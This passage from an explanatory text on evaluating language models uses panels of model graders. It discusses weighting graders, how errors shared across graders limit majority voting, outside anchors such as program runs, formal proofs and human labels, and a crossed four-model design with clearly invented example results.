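Here p is the grader's rate of agreement with people. A grader with a rate of 75% gets a weight of 1.10, and one with 60% gets 0.41, so the first counts almost three times as much. A grader that does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero.

When choosing the better of two news summaries, the panel agreed with people 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4 alone. For answers to open questions, the figures were 78.4% and 78.2%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Without GPT-4, the panel's agreement on the open questions fell to 74.0%. The panel had a clearer advantage when graders scored one text at a time on a five-point scale, with 73.3% against 69.6% for summaries and 69.4% against 63.3% for answers.

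The exam was useful mainly for keeping out bad graders. Performance dropped noticeably only when Chu and colleagues both admitted every model and weighted them all equally. An alternative exam, which needs no human labels, checks whether a model gives the same verdict when the order of the texts changes. It worked better than no exam but worse than the original. Neither exam is designed to detect self-preference, and the graders judged their own outputs, so voting reduces that bias but doesn't remove it.

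*AutoBench* (2025) describes a similar check for questions. Models score each proposed task for clarity, relevance and difficulty, and only tasks that reach set thresholds go into the test. All the models then judge all the answers.

A jury doesn't have to vote. For the olympiad proofs in the section on self-grading, Dekoninck and colleagues used three graders and took the lowest score, because they had found models too generous. If the scores for a proof differed by more than one point out of seven, each grader saw all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest of the new scores counted. (A bug meant that the limit was actually two points.)

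The jury scored GPT-5.4 at 95.2%, Gemini at 73.8% and Claude at 46.4%, all within a point of the final human grades. Taking the lowest score corrects for leniency only if at least one grader notices the flaw, and it lets a single overly harsh grader decide the result. GPT-5.4 grading alone was about as close to the human grades, but one of the three scores it gave was for its own proofs.

The human grades were not fully independent of the jury. Some geometry proofs contained pages of algebra, and for the two geometry problems the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every flaw.

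### Why a majority vote fails when errors are shared

Suppose three graders each misjudge 20 of 100 answers. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on about ten answers, so the majority is right 90% of the time. Now suppose ten of each grader's errors fall on the same ten answers and the other ten are scattered at random. The majority gets the ten shared answers wrong and about three others, so it is right 87% of the time. Adding more graders that share those ten errors can eliminate only the other three.

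Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a real panel suffers from this. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of graders with the same correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

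The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when they used the correct answers.

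These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary grading. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Combining graders works better against biases specific to one model than against biases that models share. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model's average score from the other 11 correlated with its real accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for the score it gave itself.

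### Anchors outside the models

To find the errors that models share, a tester needs some evidence that doesn't come from a model. The table lists four sources.

| Anchor | Suitable tasks | Example of cost | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Questions that a document settles | About $100 and a day of human review for each monthly set from Dekoninck and colleagues | Misread passages; biased choice of questions |
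| Program runs | Code, puzzles and calculations | Under two cents per puzzle in *A2RBench* | Misread specifications; inputs that miss faults |
| Formal proofs | Mathematics that can be stated in a proof checker's language | Automatic checking, but an expert has to review each statement | Statements that don't match the original claim; topics that are hard to formalise |
| Samples checked by people | Anything people can judge reliably | About 10 cents per label from crowd workers for Chu and colleagues | Disagreement between people; rare errors missing from the sample |

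If the task allows it, a program is usually the easiest outside check on the models' judgments. Proofs give the most certain verdicts, but preparing the statements takes so much work that Dekoninck and colleagues update their proof benchmark only every three months. The September edition has 53 problems.

Human labels can cover many more kinds of task, but the low price per label is misleading. Chu and colleagues spent about $1,600 on 15,520 labels, which covered only 100 news articles and 100 questions. Five people judged each item, and they agreed only moderately. Checking a research proof would cost far more because few people are qualified to do it.

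### A crossed design for four models

Suppose a tester wants to compare four models from different developers. Each model receives the same 100 documents and writes one question about each, with an answer key and the supporting passage. All four models then answer all 400 questions without seeing the documents, and a fifth model checks the 1,600 answers against the answer keys. The table shows invented results as percentages, with each model's score on its own test in bold.

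| Target | A's test | B's test | C's test | D's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **80** | 84 | 70 | 82 |
| B | 76 | **89** | 66 | 77 |
| C | 73 | 75 | **62** | 74 |
| D | 60 | 63 | 50 | **64** |

Margalit and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, in which 12 models wrote 35 questions each, answered all 420 and graded one another. They left self-ratings out of the ranking but published them. On a ten-point scale, models scored an average of 0.04 points higher on their own questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 higher and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 lower. These differences also reflect how difficult the questions were, so they don't measure self-bias alone.

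If models grade each other but not themselves, a strict grader lowers its competitors' scores but not its own. This matters little with 12 models, because each model's score is an average over 11 graders, but with four models it would be an average over only three. Using a fifth model as the grader avoids this problem.

The ranking should leave out the bold scores and compare each pair of models on the two tests that neither of them wrote. B then leads C by three points on both A's test and D's. By the same method, A leads B by 4.5 points and C leads D by 12.5. Simply averaging each model's remaining scores would wrongly put C ahead of B, 74.0 to 73.0, because C's average leaves out the hardest test and B's leaves out the easiest. If two of the models came from the same developer, the tester should also leave out their scores on each other's tests.

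B leads C by six questions out of 200. Suppose that on 40 questions only one of the two was right, B on 23 and C on 17. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 43% of the time, so the tester should report B and C as tied. A's nine-question lead over B is also uncertain.

The bold scores are still worth publishing because they can reveal self-bias. On B's test, A scored 84, C scored 75 and D scored 63. Based on the usual gaps between B's scores and theirs, B should have scored about 79, but it scored 89. The other three bold scores are all within three points of what the same calculation predicts, so B's test seems to favour B.

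To help find the cause, people might check 25 random questions from each test, along with the keys and the models' answers. The sample should include questions that all four models apparently got right, since an error they share with the key is graded as correct. Suppose the checkers find four wrong keys in B's sample and at most one in any other, and B gave the same wrong answer as the key all four times. The tester should then have all of B's keys checked and the answers regraded. If B's advantage disappears, wrong keys were the cause. If it remains, the choice or wording of the questions may be responsible.

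The sample also puts an upper bound on the rate of errors shared by all four models. If the checkers find none in 100 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Errors at that rate would raise every model's score by about three points without changing the ranking, so they would not be visible from the table alone.
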